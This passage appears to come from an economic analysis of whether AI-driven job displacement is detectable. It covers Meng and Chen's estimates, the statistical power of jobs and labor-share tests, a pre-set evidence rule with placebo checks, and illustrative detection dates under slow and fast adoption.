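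The weakest assumption is that AI hours rise in proportion to an occupation's measured exposure. In Meng and Chen's comparison of 22 broad occupation groups, AI hours rose with exposure only about 23% as steeply as this assumption implies. Their comparison is too coarse to be conclusive, but if the same were true of individual occupations, full conversion would open a gap of only about 1% between exposed and other jobs, and the null results would rule out almost nothing.

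AI use is so widespread that no occupation is a clean comparison group. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (2026), more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half.

Other data don't improve the result much. Job counts for 686 occupations from 2022 to 2025 give an upper bound of 0.54 to 0.63. If the estimate stayed the same, its standard error would have to shrink by 51% to 64% to rule out full conversion, which would take four to eight times as much data if errors are independent.

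Unemployment is even less informative. Meng and Chen assume that a quarter of lost jobs lead to unemployment and that 45% of unemployed people find work or stop looking each month. Under those assumptions, fewer than 3 of every 100 jobs lost since late 2022 would show up in the unemployment rate at any one time.

Danish records give a tighter limit. Meng and Chen calculate that the Danish study's range excludes job losses among young workers larger than about a third of the time AI saved. This assumes that workers who use AI because their employer encourages it save as much time as the average user. The limit also may not apply to the United States, where the labor market is different.

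Meng and Chen also projected when more precise data could settle the question. They present the projection as an illustration because they hold the spread of exposure and the mix of occupations fixed and leave out error in the AI-hours survey.

### A rule fixed in advance

Anyone who chooses a test after seeing the data can find a signal in almost any quarter. On August 6, 2026, the day the quarter's preliminary figures came out, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) interpreted the gap between output growth and hours growth as an emerging structural shift, with AI as one possible cause. By November, the figures for that quarter showed faster productivity growth than the preliminary ones, which is more consistent with that interpretation, but the smaller fall in the labor share made it less convincing.

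Results close to a threshold can also flip for technical reasons. Meng and Chen estimate their ranges by drawing random samples of occupations. One version of the Budget Lab comparison ruled out full conversion with 499 draws but not with nearly two million. Meng and Chen disclose that they made all their calibration choices after seeing results.

A rule written down before the data arrive avoids most of this. It might require all of the following:

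| Evidence | Threshold | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Employment in exposed occupations is at least 6% lower, relative to other occupations, than in 2022 | Household survey, available within weeks |
| Output | Industries that use AI most have kept growing, and their unit labor costs have fallen relative to other industries' | Industry accounts, up to a year or more later |
| Labor share | The average of four quarters is at least one point below the 2023–2025 average, without production taxes and with prices held to a steady path | BLS and BEA data that include the wage census for all four quarters |
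| AI use | Job losses are larger where workers report more AI hours | AI-hours survey by occupation |
| Placebo | The same tests find nothing in 2000–2004, 2007–2011 or 2015–2019 | Existing data |

The thresholds for jobs and the labor share are both about two standard errors. For the labor share, with σ at 0.47, a four-quarter average has a standard error of 0.41 point and the three-year baseline has one of 0.31. The combined standard error is about 0.5 point, so the one-point threshold is about two standard errors.

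The gap between young and older workers isn't in the table because it also opened around the 2001 and 2008 recessions, so it would fail the placebo test.

Removing taxes and price jumps matters because the headline share could pass the test without any new development. If the share stays at 53.0% until mid-2027, its average over the latest four quarters would be 1.3 points below the 2025 average of about 54.3%, which is enough to pass. But 0.6 point of that drop came from prices in the spring of 2026, and the remaining 0.7 point is not enough.

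The output condition will take time to test, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' (BLS) quarterly release breaks out manufacturing but not the office industries that use AI most. In the third quarter of 2026, unit labor costs fell at a 0.7% rate in nonfarm business and rose at a 2.7% rate in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Displacement in offices would produce that pattern, but the pattern was reversed in the previous quarter, when unit labor costs rose 1.2% in nonfarm business and fell 0.3% in manufacturing, according to BLS's September data.

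Requiring several conditions at once also protects against false positives from repeated testing. If noise alone has a 2.5% chance of passing the labor-share test in any year, and the years are independent, it has a 22% chance of passing at least once in ten years. The jobs data are much less likely to pass by chance at the same time.

A strict rule will miss some real displacement. If AI's true effect on the labor share were exactly one point, the share would meet the rule only about half the time. The minimum detectable effect is about 1.4 points.

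### Dates under slow and fast adoption

The dates depend mostly on how fast the time savings grow. In the slow case below, they keep rising at the recent pace, about half a percentage point of work hours a year. In the fast case, they double every year, from 2.2% in mid-2026 to 4.4% in mid-2027 and 8.8% in mid-2028. Each case has one version in which employers turn all of the saved time into job cuts, and another in which they turn half of it into job cuts and workers keep the rest as an easier day.

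The table shows when each test would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, allowing for the time agencies take to publish data. The jobs test needs reported savings of about 4% of hours under full conversion, roughly double the level of early 2026. The labor-share test needs a similar level, because some of AI's effect is already in the 2023–2025 baseline. The survey had no question about time savings before late 2024, so the calculation assumes savings averaged about 1.2% over the baseline years.

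| Adoption | Saved time that becomes job cuts | Jobs test | Labor-share test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | All | July 2027 | March 2028 |
| Fast | Half | July 2028 | December 2028 |
| Slow | All | Early 2030 | September 2030 |
| Slow | Half | About 2037 | About 2035 |

These are illustrations, not forecasts, and most of their errors would make the true dates later. The jobs test assumes that AI hours rise in proportion to exposure. If they rise less steeply, as the comparison of 22 occupation groups suggests, the gap between exposed and other jobs grows more slowly. A trend in the labor share matters most in the slow cases. A decline of a quarter point a year would lower the share by about a point by 2030, which is most of the effect the test is meant to detect. In those cases the share alone could never be convincing.

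A recession might delay a credible signal by two or three years, because the output condition would fail while sales were falling and the jobs test would mean little until hiring recovered elsewhere.

Displacement could also show up sooner than the table implies. If AI agents take over whole jobs, the job losses won't appear in a survey that asks workers how much time AI saves them. Employment in some occupations could drop by 20% or 30% while reported time savings stay low, and a drop that large would be obvious within months.

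Better data would help more than waiting. Meng and Chen recommend that anyone tracking AI and jobs report AI hours for each occupation alongside employment, for the same group of workers. The same survey team has started to do part of this. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) measure the share of workers in each occupation who use AI and the share who use it for each task. With matching figures on hours, researchers could run the jobs test without assuming how AI use varies with exposure, which is the assumption that most weakens the null results.
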